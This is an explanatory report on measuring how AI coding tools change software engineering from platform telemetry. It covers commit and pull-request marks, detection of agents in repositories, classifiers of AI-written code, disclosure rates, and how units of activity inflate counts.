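# Using developer platform data to measure how AI changes software engineering

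## What developer platforms record and what counts as a change in practice

Software developers do much of their work through a few online services that keep records of it. Code hosts such as GitHub, the largest, store a project's files and a history of every change. Package registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python, distribute finished software components and count the downloads. Makers of programming tools log which features people use and how often. Records like these, which a platform or tool produces automatically as people and programs use it, are called telemetry. Since AI coding assistants became widely available in 2022, economists, software researchers and forecasters have used telemetry to estimate how fast AI is spreading through software work and whether it is changing that work.

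Forecasters of AI progress have several reasons to watch these series. Programmers adopted language models early and in large numbers, so AI's effects on an occupation will probably show up among them first. According to GitHub's documentation, an event in a public project reaches the public feed between thirty seconds and six hours after it happens, while a survey takes weeks or months. Counts from real projects also give some evidence of whether people trust models with real work, which benchmark scores don't measure. And since AI companies build their models by writing and running code, a large speed-up in programming could speed up AI research too.

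Platform data can be detailed enough to compare changes in use with particular launches. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) plots the number of developers who first used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, each week. That number climbed sharply around the release of the Opus 4 model in late May 2025. The number for Codex, OpenAI's rival tool, jumped in early June 2025, when OpenAI let it use the internet, then stayed roughly level through the launch of GPT-5 and two successors. Better models are therefore only one possible cause of changes in the number of new users.

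### One change, from a laptop to a user

Suppose Ana maintains a small open-source library that converts dates between formats, and a user reports that it wrongly rejects 29 February. The project is kept in a repository, which GitHub's glossary likens to a project's folder, except that it also stores each file's revision history. Ana opens a branch, a parallel version of the code that she can edit without changing the main one, and corrects two lines. She then makes a commit, which nobody else can see yet. A commit is a bundle of related edits that Git, the version-control program on her laptop, saves with a unique ID, her name, the time and a short message.

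Ana next pushes her work, sending it to the copy of the repository on GitHub. A single push may contain one commit or many. She then opens a pull request, a proposal to bring the branch's changes into the main version, which has its own discussion page. An automatic process called continuous integration builds the library, runs its tests and marks her commit as a pass or a fail. Her co-maintainer Ben reviews the code by reading it and asks for a test that covers leap years, so Ana adds a second commit. Ben approves the pull request and merges it into the main version. If he chooses to squash the commits, GitHub combines the two into one, and the main history then contains half as many commits as Ana made.

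To get the fix to users, Ana publishes a release, a numbered version of the library that others can install, and uploads it to a package registry. Other people's programs often fetch the new version automatically, because their own continuous integration rebuilds everything several times a day. With the fix, a hotel website that uses the library starts accepting bookings for 29 February.

| Step | Record | Who can see it |
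|---|---|---|
| Typing, with or without AI suggestions | Counts of suggestions and acceptances | The tool's vendor |
| Commit | ID, author, time, message, edited lines | Ana alone until she pushes; then anyone with access to the repository |
| Push | Account, branch, time, ID of the newest commit before and after | Everyone if the repository is public; otherwise GitHub and the people the owner admits |
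| Pull request, review, merge | Each action, with account and time | As for a push |
| Continuous integration | Pass or fail for each commit | As for a push |
| Release | Version, time, description | As for a push |
| Visits to the repository and copies of it | Totals for the past 14 days | The project's maintainers and GitHub |
| Package download | Count by package and date | The registry, which usually publishes totals |

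Outsiders work mostly from the public rows of this table. GitHub's event feed gives the account, repository and time of each push, but neither a list nor a count of the commits in it. The feed also covers only the last thirty days, so anyone who wants a longer series needs an archive that somebody kept at the time, or must query projects one by one. Outsiders also cannot see work in private repositories. *Octoverse* (2025), GitHub's annual report, put the share of public repositories at 63%, but It's FOSS's *GitHub’s 2025 Report Reveals Some Surprising Developer Trends* noted that 81.5% of contributions went to private ones. GitHub generally counts both public and private activity in its published totals, but nobody outside the company can reproduce those totals.

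Tool vendors hold data that code hosts lack. Cursor, which sells a code editor with AI built in, records which users accept suggestions with a keypress and which hand whole tasks to an agent. InfoQ (2026) reported from the company's figures that Cursor had 2.5 times as many suggestion users as agent users in March 2025, and that about a year later agent users outnumbered suggestion users two to one. Cursor can also link conversations with agents to the code they produce. It found that in June 2026 about a third of one-message conversations with its cloud agents led to a pull request, and developers merged 67% of those. Over four in five conversations of twelve or more turns led to a pull request, and developers merged 59% of those. Multiplying these rates gives merged code from roughly 22% of short conversations and nearly 50% of long ones. This does not prove that longer conversations work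 better, because people may persist longer with tasks they care about. Only Cursor could make this comparison, and it concerns the company's own product.

### Three generations of AI coding tools

The tool Ana used determines how much of AI's part in her fix would show in these records. Demirer and colleagues divide the tools into three generations. The first was autocomplete. GitHub Copilot, launched in June 2022, proposed the next few lines as the developer typed. From early 2025, vendors offered coding agents. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines a coding agent as a language model that runs in a loop with access to tools and works towards a goal. The software around the model sends it the task, carries out each action the model outputs (such as opening a file, editing it or running the tests), returns the result, and repeats until the model marks the task as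 finished.

Synchronous agents run this loop alongside the developer, who watches, approves or corrects the edits, and usually makes the commit. Asynchronous agents work alone. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025. A developer assigns it an issue (a written bug report or request), as they would a colleague, and the agent starts a virtual machine in the cloud, edits the code, runs tests and pushes its commits to a draft pull request. The distinction is blurry because Claude Code and Codex can work either way, depending largely on how closely the developer supervises them.

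Autocomplete leaves almost no public trace because Git doesn't record how code was written. When a developer accepts a suggestion, the text enters her file exactly as if she had typed it. When she commits, Git saves a snapshot of the project's files under her name, and anyone can compare it with the previous snapshot to see which lines changed. Code pasted from a chatbot is recorded the same way. Agents, which often write commit messages and open pull requests themselves, tend to leave signs of AI use, such as a co-author line or a configuration file, although users can switch many of these off.

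Demirer and colleagues needed different data for different tools. To find autocomplete users, they needed confidential Copilot subscription records from Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they used only records from 2022, when the subscription included no other AI tool. They could identify users of asynchronous agents from public pull requests. They matched each AI adopter with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, partly because a developer from the same year who showed no trace of AI use might well have been using it anyway.

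In any public data series that begins before 2025, a programmer who relied on autocomplete for three years and then switched to an agent appears as a new user of AI, because the data lack the earlier use. Part of the steep rise in traces during 2025 must come from programmers like this, but it is hard to tell from public data how much.

### Adoption, intensity, output, practice and productivity

People who write about AI and programming often confuse five concepts. Adoption is whether a person or project uses AI at all. Intensity is how much of the work involves AI. Output is the amount of work finished in a period, measured in a stated unit such as commits or releases. Practice is who writes, reviews, tests and releases the software, and in what steps. Productivity is output divided by input, usually hours of labour.

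Adoption, intensity, output, productivity and practice can each change while the others stay the same. For example, a team of five maintains a booking system for clinics. Three members use a coding agent, which contributes to 10% of commits. The team ships ten improvements a month, and a colleague reviews each one before the merge. If a fourth member tries the agent and another uses it less, so that the share stays at 10%, only adoption rises. If the same three people use the agent in 30% of commits but spend the time they save checking its work, only intensity rises. If everybody works a fifth more hours and the team ships twelve improvements, output rises but productivity doesn't. If the team drops the review before each merge, relies on automatic tests, and spends the hours saved writing more tests, its practice changes but it still ships ten improvements a month. If a faster test server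 lets the team finish those ten improvements in four days a week instead of five, productivity rises by a quarter and nothing else changes.

Repository data alone would show the extra output and the missing reviews, and it would show the shifts in adoption and intensity if the agent marked its commits. It would not show the productivity gain, because a code host does not record hours. Demirer and colleagues use weekly commits as their main measure of task-level productivity. This interpretation assumes that the hours behind a week's commits stay roughly the same.

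Adoption and intensity also differ in real data. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) compares traces of agents in 12,794 projects created after August 2025 with those in 127,670 older ones. By its conservative estimate, 72% of the new projects had adopted agents, against 26% of the old. This measure counts a project with one assisted commit in two hundred the same as one that agents wrote almost entirely. For intensity, the paper uses the share of each project's commits that had an agent's help. Among projects with both agent files and at least one assisted commit, that share exceeded a fifth in 52% of the new projects and 26% of the old. So newer projects are more likely to use agents, and those that do use them more heavily. However, many of the new projects are themselves tools for AI agents, and one would expect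 their developers to use agents more than most.

The unit of output needs to be stated because the estimated effect of AI depends heavily on it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% among developers who adopted them, but releases by only 30%. Jay Parikh, a Microsoft executive, said at GitHub's 2026 conference, "Completed work, not more code, is the output that matters." Code hosts, however, are far better at counting code than completed work.

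### From use to forecast

Using telemetry to forecast the future of software work depends on six steps: people use AI; some of that use is recorded; someone counts the records; the counts are comparable over time; they support a conclusion about practice; and that conclusion supports a forecast. For example, GitHub announced in October 2026 that AI agents had written the first draft of more than 40% of the pull requests opened in September, up from 17% in March. That was 110 million pull requests in September, about six times the March number, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026).

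Trends in platform traces can track trends in AI use only if the fraction of AI work that carries a mark stays fairly steady. GitHub's figures show why this matters. They imply about 108 million pull requests in March, some 90 million of them not counted as first drafted by an agent, and up to 275 million in September, as many as 165 million of them not counted that way. The supposedly human remainder grew by half or more in six months. People may have become busier, rule-following bots may have multiplied, or agents may have opened pull requests that GitHub could not recognise as theirs. The published totals are consistent with all three explanations.

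A count depends on the unit chosen and on who acted. If an agent opens three rival pull requests for one task and the developer merges one, the total still rises by three. Counts from different dates are comparable only if they use the same definition. GitHub had to recalculate its push totals for 2024 and 2025 before it could compare them with the 2026 figure. Robbes and colleagues ran the same detection rules on their older projects twice, and the conservative adoption estimate rose from 22% in late February 2026 to 26% in early April. New projects cannot explain that rise, since none entered the sample. But the measure can hardly fall, because a project with one assisted commit from 2025 still counts as an adopter in 2026 even if its developers have stopped using agents.

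Commentators tend to move fastest when they infer changes in practice from platform data. GitHub's *What 986 million code pushes say about the developer workflow in 2025* concluded from totals of commits and new repositories that the way people code, review and ship had changed. It may have, but these totals would look much the same if developers had kept every habit and done more of everything. Evidence of a new practice would have to come from records of the process itself, such as who reviewed the code, how long the review took and which tests ran. The share of pull requests drafted by agents is better evidence than totals because it bears on who writes the code, though not on who checks it.

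For forecasting, a series must also be a leading indicator, meaning that its movements predict a later outcome better than the outcome's own past does. Even a sound series can fail this test because a share cannot exceed 100%. Once a share has passed 40%, it can grow by at most a factor of 2.5, however much it changed between March and September. A forecaster making a prediction about 2027 therefore has to know what happens to the drafts after the agents submit them.

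## Detecting AI use in code repositories

An AI mark is a machine-readable sign in a repository that somebody used AI on the work. For example, if Ana asks Claude Code to fix the leap-year bug and commit the change, the tool by default adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author. Anyone with a copy of the repository can search for that line. If Ana had pasted the same fix from a chatbot, or turned that line off, the commit would have no mark. A count of marks therefore depends on both how much developers use AI and how often they or their tools mark that use.

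### Four types of mark

In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) sort marks of AI use into four types. They searched World of Code, a research archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories from GitHub and other hosts.

Some agents have an account with their own name and email address. The census calls these "bot accounts", although a language model, not a fixed set of rules, decides what they do. OpenHands, an open-source agent, commits this way, so searching for one email address finds its commits. Other tools write a signature into the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit" (Replit is a website for building apps) or Claude Code's co-author line. Aider, a command-line tool, keeps the developer as author but adds "(aider)" to their name. Other tools leave little or no trace in the commits and can be detected only by a configuration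 file in the repository, which contains settings or written instructions for the agent.

| Type of mark | Example | Found in the December 2024 data | Correct matches in samples checked by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits | 100% of 92 |
| Message signature | Replit | 385,668 commits | 90.5% of 95 |
| Altered author name | Aider | 25,215 commits | 86.8% of 38 |
| Configuration file only | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects | 92.0% of 50 |

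The samples in the last column each cover several tools and come from the April 2026 data. Some errors are hard to avoid. When Khosravani and Mockus searched the October 2025 data for authors with the display name Claude, none of the eight matches they checked was the agent, because Claude is also a person's name.

Searching for only one type of mark would miss most use of some tools. Aider's configuration file appears in only four projects in the archive, but 355 developers used the tool for more than 25,000 commits. Copilot's files appear in 92,276 projects, but fewer than 0.5% of commits carry its mark.

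A configuration file shows that someone set up a tool, which is weaker evidence of AI use than a signed commit. Of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file in the April 2026 data, 63.6% also had at least one commit signed by Claude. In the rest, developers may have tried the tool once and dropped it, or may use it every day with the signature turned off. Even a signed commit doesn't show how much the AI contributed, because the developer may have rewritten half the code or never read it.

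### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

In the October 2025 data, Khosravani and Mockus found 28,154 commits under Claude Code's own email address. Adding commits whose messages carried its signature raised the total to 850,157, thirty times as many. Claude Code ranked second among agents, behind Copilot's agent, but would have ranked fifth if they had counted by email address alone.

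Much of this gap comes from the choice of baseline. Claude Code normally commits under the developer's name, so a search for its own account was bound to find little. The published figures imply that a search for message signatures alone would have found over 99% of the combined total, so for this tool, knowing which mark it leaves matters much more than combining every method.

The combined figure is also a minimum. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, searched GitHub on 20 October 2025 and found about 2.7 million commits for Claude Code's address. GitHub's totals are approximate and may include copies of projects that the census removes, but a threefold difference suggests that the archive had missed many commits.

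Agents rank differently by pull requests than by commits. Khosravani and Mockus compared their commit counts with AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 agent-written pull requests that Li, Zhang and Hassan collected from December 2024 to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
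| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex, the largest agent by pull requests, hardly appears among commits, and Claude Code comes last by pull requests. Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how people use the tools. Codex often works in the cloud and hands over a finished pull request. If the maintainer squashes its commits when merging, the single commit that reaches the main version carries no sign of Codex. Claude Code typically runs on the developer's machine and signs each commit, and the developer opens any pull request. For the months that AIDev covers, the pull request data missed 79% of the repositories in which the census had found Claude Code. The census found Codex in only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where Codex had opened pull requests.

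The zero for Cursor probably comes from searching for the wrong pattern. Khosravani and Mockus tested a guess that Cursor adds a tag to the author's name, which it doesn't appear to do. Robbes and colleagues instead searched GitHub in October 2025 for commits that credit the address of Cursor's agent and got about 40,700 matches. The two populations therefore probably overlap more than the table suggests.

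What an agent seems to do also depends on whether a researcher looks at pull requests or commits. Devin can be identified in both, and it looks mainly like a repair tool in its commits but not in its pull requests. Of its pull requests with a conventional title, 45% were for new features and 27% were for fixes, compared with 21% and 46% of its commits. Part of the difference is probably due to single pull requests that add a feature but contain several commits fixing it along the way. The samples also come from different projects and periods.

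### Estimating the share of projects that use agents

Robbes and colleagues count projects instead of commits, which lets them combine every kind of trace. In *Agentic Much?* they look for agent files, agents named as authors or co-authors of commits, branch names that agents use (such as those beginning "copilot/"), and labels on pull requests. They maintain 196 detection rules for 63 tools. The census mistakenly describes their method as a count of pull requests from bot accounts.

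The sample starts from GitHub projects with at least ten stars, which users give to bookmark projects they like. It excludes forks (copies of other projects) and includes only projects with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and some activity in the three months before late August 2025. That left 128,018 analysable projects. The filters remove abandoned repositories and classroom exercises, along with most of what GitHub hosts.

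To measure how often the rules wrongly detected AI use, two of the researchers checked about 400 matches of each kind. They found 8 clear errors among 397 commits and 1 among 398 pull requests. About 4 to 5% of the files and commits were borderline, such as files that set up automated code review rather than code writing. They had already dropped a rule that looked for CONVENTIONS.md, a filename Aider's website recommends, because many projects use that name for ordinary advice to human contributors.

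One search can detect agent use even when developers tried to keep the agent's files out of view. It checks the list, found in most repositories, of files that Git should leave out of the public copy. If that list names an agent's files, somebody on the project probably has them. In February 2026, this search found 2,606 projects that showed no other agent file.

With these included, 15,467 projects (12.08%) had files showing evidence of agents. Another 12,951 had no such files but had marked commits or pull requests. Together, the two groups give the conservative estimate of 22.20% of projects.

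The high estimate, 28.66%, allows for projects that use agents and leave no trace. Only 61% of projects with file evidence also had marked commits. Robbes and colleagues assume that the same share of agent-using projects without files have marked commits. The 12,951 projects they found through commits alone would then be 61% of about 21,220 agent-using projects without files. Adding the 15,467 projects with files gives 36,687.

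Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. They catch, tag and release some fish, then catch a second batch and estimate the population from the fraction that carries tags. The method works only if being caught once doesn't change a fish's chance of being caught again. The equivalent condition is unlikely to hold for developers, because those who turn off Claude's signature are probably also more likely than average to keep agent files out of their repositories, so both searches miss them. That would put the true figure above 28.66%, so the "high" estimate is not an upper bound.

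The estimates could also be too high, since projects that have given up on agents still count as adopters. Robbes and colleagues tested this on the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in their share of marked commits. Half of them had added or edited an agent file after the drop. Projects are unlikely to maintain instructions for a tool nobody uses, so many of these had probably kept using agents but stopped marking their commits.

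An earlier run of the analysis, in October 2025, gave a range of 15.85% to 22.60%. By February 2026, the conservative estimate had risen by about six percentage points. Some of the increase may come from better detection rules, since the researchers revise their list when tools change.

*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the rate of AI use was more than twice as high in projects created after August 2025 as in older ones. The conservative estimates are 72% for the newer projects and 26% for the older ones. The high estimates, which are meant to correct for hidden use, are 76.15% and 32.89% for April 2026. Developers of newer projects also seem more willing to leave traces of AI use. Among projects with file evidence of it, 73% of the newer ones had marked commits, compared with 65% of the older ones. This accounts for a small part of the difference,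 since the newer projects' rate is 2.7 times the older projects' rate on the conservative estimates and 2.3 times on the high ones.

### Why two counts of commits disagree

Project counts are a poor measure of how much code involves AI. One can instead calculate the share of commits marked as involving AI in a set of projects, but this share varies greatly depending on which projects are included.

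*Who's Writing Open Source Code?*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, examined about 24,000 commits from the first half of 2026. RedMonk picked fifteen widely used projects, five each with small, medium and large numbers of contributors. Under 1% of the commits had an agent as the author or named an AI tool in a co-author line. RedMonk presents this as a minimum, because any unmarked AI code would raise the true figure. It is a minimum for these fifteen projects but not necessarily for open source in general, since other projects could have a lower marked share.

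A wider scan covers the same six months in 5,682 GitHub repositories, which hold the code for the most-depended-on packages in sixteen registries. Beyond the marks RedMonk counted, it includes lines crediting an AI tool with assistance and attribution formats specific to certain tools. It found marks in 4.13% of commits. Because both the sample and the detector differ from RedMonk's, running the wider scan's software on RedMonk's fifteen projects separates the effects of the two differences. The figures below exclude merge commits, which mostly just join branches.

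| Projects | Commits | Marked, RedMonk's two kinds of mark | Marked, all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedMonk's fifteen | 17,323 | 94 (0.54%) | 182 (1.05%) |
| Critical packages | 308,354 | 11,002 (3.57%) | 12,720 (4.13%) |

Switching to the other sample of projects with the same detector raises the share of marked commits more than sixfold, while switching detectors adds about half a percentage point in either sample. That half point still nearly doubles RedMonk's small figure, and within a single project the choice of detector can matter more than anything else. In go-git, 269 of 731 commits over a year were marked, and RedMonk's rules would have caught 12 of them.

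The choice of projects matters so much because RedMonk favoured C, an old language common in operating systems. Many of the most critical small projects are in C, so RedMonk favoured it at every project size to keep language differences from confusing the comparison between sizes. The packages at the top of the registries' dependency lists include many smaller, newer and company-run projects. Neither set is a random sample of software.

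Marked commits are also concentrated in a few repositories. In the year to late July 2026, ten repositories accounted for 41% of the marked commits in the wider scan, and a hundred accounted for 85%. Of the 3,533 repositories with any activity, only 687 had at least one marked commit.

The average for NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET platform, is misleading because it mostly reflects Microsoft's use of its own agent rather than AI use among .NET developers in general. NuGet's packages had the highest marked share of any large registry, 6.84%, compared with 3.72% for npm. But repositories belonging to Microsoft and its product groups supplied 2,716 of NuGet's 2,842 marked commits, nearly all of them made by agents working under their own accounts. Without those repositories, NuGet's share falls to 0.88%, below that of every other large registry.

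### Marked share and disclosure rate

Even within a fixed set of projects, a rising marked share has two possible sources. The relation is

marked share = AI-assisted share × disclosure rate,

where the AI-assisted share is the fraction of commits that involved AI and the disclosure rate is the fraction of those that carry a mark. If AI helped with 40 of 100 commits and a quarter of the 40 carry a mark, the marked share is 10%.

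In the critical packages, the monthly marked share rose from 0.48% in August 2025 to 5.32% in July 2026, about elevenfold. Very different histories would produce exactly these figures:

| What changed | AI-assisted share | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only use | 4.8% to 53.2% | 10% throughout |
| Only disclosure | 60% throughout | 0.8% to 8.9% |
| Both, equally | 16% to 53.2% | 3% to 10% |
| Use fell, disclosure rose | 60% to 50% | 0.8% to 10.6% |

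The marks alone give only a lower bound on AI use. Since the disclosure rate cannot exceed 100%, AI contributed to at least 5.32% of commits in July 2026.

Agents' own accounts produced 0.40% of commits at the start of the period and 0.41% at the end, so almost all of the rise came from developers' commits that declare AI's help. The steepest part came from Claude Code's co-author lines, which rose from 97 in December 2025 to 325 in January, 753 in February and 2,037 in March, while the number of repositories with them went from 39 to 190. Over the same months, Cursor's co-author lines rose from 1 to 48 and Copilot's from 1 to 2. If developers had become more willing to admit to using AI, marks from all the tools should have risen together. The pattern looks more like people taking up Claude Code, for which Anthropic released two new models in February.

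This still doesn't show that the AI-assisted share rose elevenfold, because the disclosure rate is an average over all the tools people use and can change when they switch tools. Suppose AI assists 40 of every 100 commits in a project, all through autocomplete, which leaves no mark. If half of those commits move to an agent that signs every second commit, the marked share rises from zero to 10%, although AI assists as many commits as before. RedMonk recognised this problem in its own data. It judged that new tools and new co-author lines had probably both contributed to the increase, but saw no way to separate their effects.

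Developers also hide marks on purpose. Robbes and colleagues found projects whose written instructions tell Claude Code not to sign, and one kind of set-up that automatically removes the labels Codex attaches to pull requests. Projects with AI-related labels such as "openai" and "llm" were far more likely than average to contain agent files, but among those with marked commits, the marked share was average or slightly lower. Robbes and colleagues suspect that people who know the tools well are more likely to know how to turn the marks off. If so, the disclosure rate is lowest among some of the heaviest users, and comparing marked shares can rank communities' AI use in the wrong order.

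Measuring the disclosure rate directly requires a record of AI use that doesn't depend on marks. A vendor that can match its own logs to its customers' commits, as Cursor can match conversations to code, could calculate the rate for its own tool. The rate would need regular updating because tool makers change which marks their products leave by default.

### Finding AI use without marks

Researchers who lack such logs can look for AI's style in the code. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise Python functions written by AI. A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones, and a function is a named block of code that does one job, such as checking whether a year is a leap year.

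Training the classifier required examples reliably labeled as human or AI code, which were hard to find. The human examples were functions from 2018, before capable code-writing models existed, plus some human-written functions from 2022 and 2024 because programming style changes over time. To produce the AI examples, one language model described each human function in English and a second model wrote a new function from the description alone. The two functions in each pair did nearly the same thing, so the classifier had to learn differences in style rather than subject. Using two models also kept the AI version from copying the human one too closely.

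The classifier scored an AUC of 0.964 on examples it had not seen in training, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen AI-written function a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one 96.4% of the time. Daniotti and colleagues then applied it to 31 million functions from 2019 to 2024. They estimated that by December 2024 AI was writing 30.1% of the Python functions contributed by developers in the United States. The share was between 21% and 25% in Germany, France and India, but only about 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The American share jumped after the releases of Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, as one would expect if the classifier was detecting real use. In 2024, newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%.

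If AI had also assisted 30% of commits to the critical packages in August 2025, the 0.48% that were marked would imply a disclosure rate of 1.6%. The comparison is loose because the 30% is for Python functions written by Americans, while the 0.48% is for commits in every language by developers everywhere. But it suggests that only a tiny part of AI use was marked at the time, which is plausible because much of that use was autocomplete and pasted code.

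The 30% figure warrants caution. The AI examples were complete, unedited functions from a model, whereas developers often edit a model's output or write half a function and let the model finish it. A high score on these examples may not carry over to such mixed code. The human examples were mostly several years older than the code in question. The study also covers only open-source Python on GitHub, which matters especially for China, where many programmers use Gitee, a rival host.

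Daniotti and colleagues checked whether their classifier's false positives fell mainly on busy programmers. They looked at code written before AI coding tools existed, when any function the classifier flagged was a mistake, and found that the share of a programmer's code that was flagged did not predict how much they produced. For the later years, they estimate that a developer who moves to 30% AI use makes 2.4% more commits per quarter. Random classification errors tend to shrink such an estimate towards zero, so the true association is probably somewhat larger.

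Others have looked at the words people use to describe their changes. One public tracker groups the vocabulary of recent pull requests into eight clusters and plots how common each one is per day. A cluster rich in words that programmers associate with Claude has grown quickly. "Sidecar", for example, is 3.6 times as likely to appear in it. The tracker's maker warns that this measures the spread of a vocabulary, not of Claude, because the method has no labelled examples of Claude's writing. Many of the words also predate Claude. "Seam", meaning a place where one can change a program's behaviour without editing the code there, appeared in a well-known book on software maintenance about twenty years ago.

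In *AgenTag*, Ghaleb (2026) used 33,580 agent-written pull requests from AIDev as labelled examples, along with 6,618 that the dataset lists as human. He first deleted every explicit mark of AI use he could find: signature lines, links to tools, standard templates and the tools' names. He then trained a model on what remained, including the wording of descriptions and commit messages, the added code, and features such as the number of files changed.

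The model could usually still identify which agent had written a pull request. Using text alone, Ghaleb reports an F1 score of 0.95 with the marks deleted and 0.97 with them left in, averaged across agents and weighted by each agent's number of pull requests. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the cases and raises few false alarms. The agents have recognisable habits. In 97% of Copilot's pull requests, the first commit is called "Initial plan". Codex's commit messages have a median length of 35 characters, compared with 231 for Claude Code's, even without its signature.

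Separating agents from people is harder. The score was 0.89, or 0.85 using only the title and description. Some of that may reflect differences between projects rather than authors, because the human pull requests came from repositories with more than 500 stars and the agents' came from repositories with as few as 100. Performance also declined over time. When Ghaleb trained the model on the earliest 70% of agent pull requests and tested it on the rest, from a few months later, the average score across the five agents fell from 0.81 to 0.75. The score for Claude Code, which had few examples, was only 0.43.

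In Ghaleb's tests, code was of little help in identifying who had written it, while Daniotti and colleagues rely entirely on code. The two results are compatible. Most of Ghaleb's tests involve identifying which of five agents wrote something, and agents built on similar models may well produce similar code that still differs from a person's. He also used existing software to summarise the code without adapting it to the task, while Daniotti and colleagues retrained theirs. Still, the contrast is a reason to test the Python classifier on real, edited code whose origin is known.

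### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier's flagged share is not yet an estimate of AI use, because the classifier misses some AI work and wrongly flags some human work. Let *p* be the true AI-written share, *r* the recall (the fraction of AI work that the classifier flags) and *f* the false-positive rate (the fraction of human work that it flags). The flagged share *q* is then

*q* = *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*),

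and solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

If a classifier flags 32% of functions, with a false-positive rate of 5% and a recall of 80%, the estimated share of functions written by AI is *p* = (0.32 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.36. In a sample of 1,000 functions, AI would then have written 360. The classifier would flag 288 of those and 32 of the 640 human-written ones, for a total of 320, which matches the 32% flagged.

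A search for marks is a special case of this. It almost never flags human work, so *f* is close to zero, and its recall is the disclosure rate. The formula then reduces to the marked share divided by the disclosure rate.

The correction requires accurate values of *r* and *f*. If recall were 60% instead of 80%, the same 32% of functions flagged would mean that AI wrote 49% of them. Errors in *f* matter most when AI use is rare. If the classifier flags 6% of functions, the estimate is 1.3% when *f* is 5% and zero when *f* is 6%. An AUC or F1 score doesn't provide *r* and *f*, which depend on the threshold the researcher sets for flagging a function.

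The supposedly human examples may also contain AI work. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the pull requests that AIDev lists as human have text disclosing an agent's help. If a researcher measured the false-positive rate of the classifier above on a sample with 5% AI work, the apparent rate would rise from 5% to 8.75%, and the estimate of *p* would fall from 36% to about 33%.

Detection gets harder when people start to write like models. Programmers who discuss Claude's vocabulary online report catching themselves using it in conversation, and one wrote that his company had put "seam" into its descriptions of roles and responsibilities. Developers who read model-written code all day may pick up its layout and comment style in the same way, and the classifier would then flag their unaided work more often.

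Suppose AI's true share stays at 36% while the false-positive rate climbs from 5% to 15%. The flagged share rises from 32% to 38.4%. A researcher who still uses the old rate would calculate an AI share of 44.5% and wrongly report rapid growth. A drop in recall causes the opposite error. If new models write more plainly, or users tell them to avoid the telltale words, recall might fall from 80% to 60%. With the false-positive rate still at 5%, the flagged share would then drop to 24.8%, and a researcher using the old recall would calculate an AI share of about 26% even though the true share was still 36%.

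The remedy is to measure *r* and *f* again for each period, using current models and people known to be working without AI. Human-written samples get harder to collect every year. Code from 2018 is certainly human, but it cannot show how people write after years of working beside these tools, and recent code from a public repository may be AI-written. Researchers would have to watch volunteers program without AI, and the volunteers would need to be typical of the developers in the data. Even with perfect measurements of *r* and *f*, the estimate would become less precise as human and AI code grew more alike. With a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 40%, an error of two points in the flagged share moves the estimate by five points. If the two rates became equal, the classifier would flag the same share of functions whether AI had written all of them or none.

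## Units of activity and double counting

A marked share is a fraction whose denominator is the total number of commits or pull requests. That total is also hard to interpret, because developers and their tools can divide the same work into very different numbers of pieces.

Headlines about coding activity mostly count commits, pushes, pull requests, lines of code or repositories, and none of these units represents a fixed amount of work.

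### One task, one commit or fifty

Suppose Ana wants her date library to handle time zones, and the finished change is 120 lines long however she makes it. If she pastes the code from a chatbot, she might commit once and push straight to the main version. If she uses a coding agent, it might take fifty actions, and commit and push after each one. Smith (2026), in *Coding Agents Broke Git's Scaling Math. GitHub Is Rebuilding to Keep Up*, quotes the GitHub engineer Brian Celenza, who wrote that an agent in a tight loop "commits or checkpoints after nearly every action".

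| How Ana does the task | Commits pushed | Pushes | Pull requests opened | Commits added to the main version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes code from a chatbot | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Runs an agent and merges normally | 50 | 50 | 1 | 51 |
| Runs an agent and squashes | 50 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs three agents, squashes and merges the best attempt | 150 | 150 | 3 | 1 |

The fifty-first commit in the second row is the one Git adds to join the branch to the main version. Squashing keeps the branch's individual commits out of the main version. An analyst who counts commits there would then see no difference between Ana pasting code and Ana running three agents at once, while one who counts pushes would see 150 times as much activity with the agents.

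Some real tasks produce far more than fifty commits. Rickard's *Pushing 4.7M Commits an Hour* mentions that a rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, produced 695 commits an hour for two weeks. If that rate held around the clock, the rewrite produced about 117,000 commits a week. By comparison, Conffab's *damn claude, that’s a lot of commits*, which relays an analysis by the developer Paul Kinlan, reports that Claude Code made 180,000 commits across public GitHub in the week of 29 September 2025.

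Heavy agent use does not always produce such numbers. Willison (2025) quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who reported that the tool wrote all of his code over thirty days. In that time he merged 259 pull requests containing 497 commits, an average of fewer than two commits each. He added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000, for a total of 78,000 changed lines and a net growth of 2,000.

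Studies can count pull requests opened or pull requests merged. In an undated comparison by Willison, users of OpenAI's Codex Cloud had opened 1.9 million and merged 1.6 million, while GitHub's Copilot agent had 247,000 opened and 152,000 merged. Codex therefore had 7.7 times as many opened pull requests as Copilot and 10.5 times as many merged.

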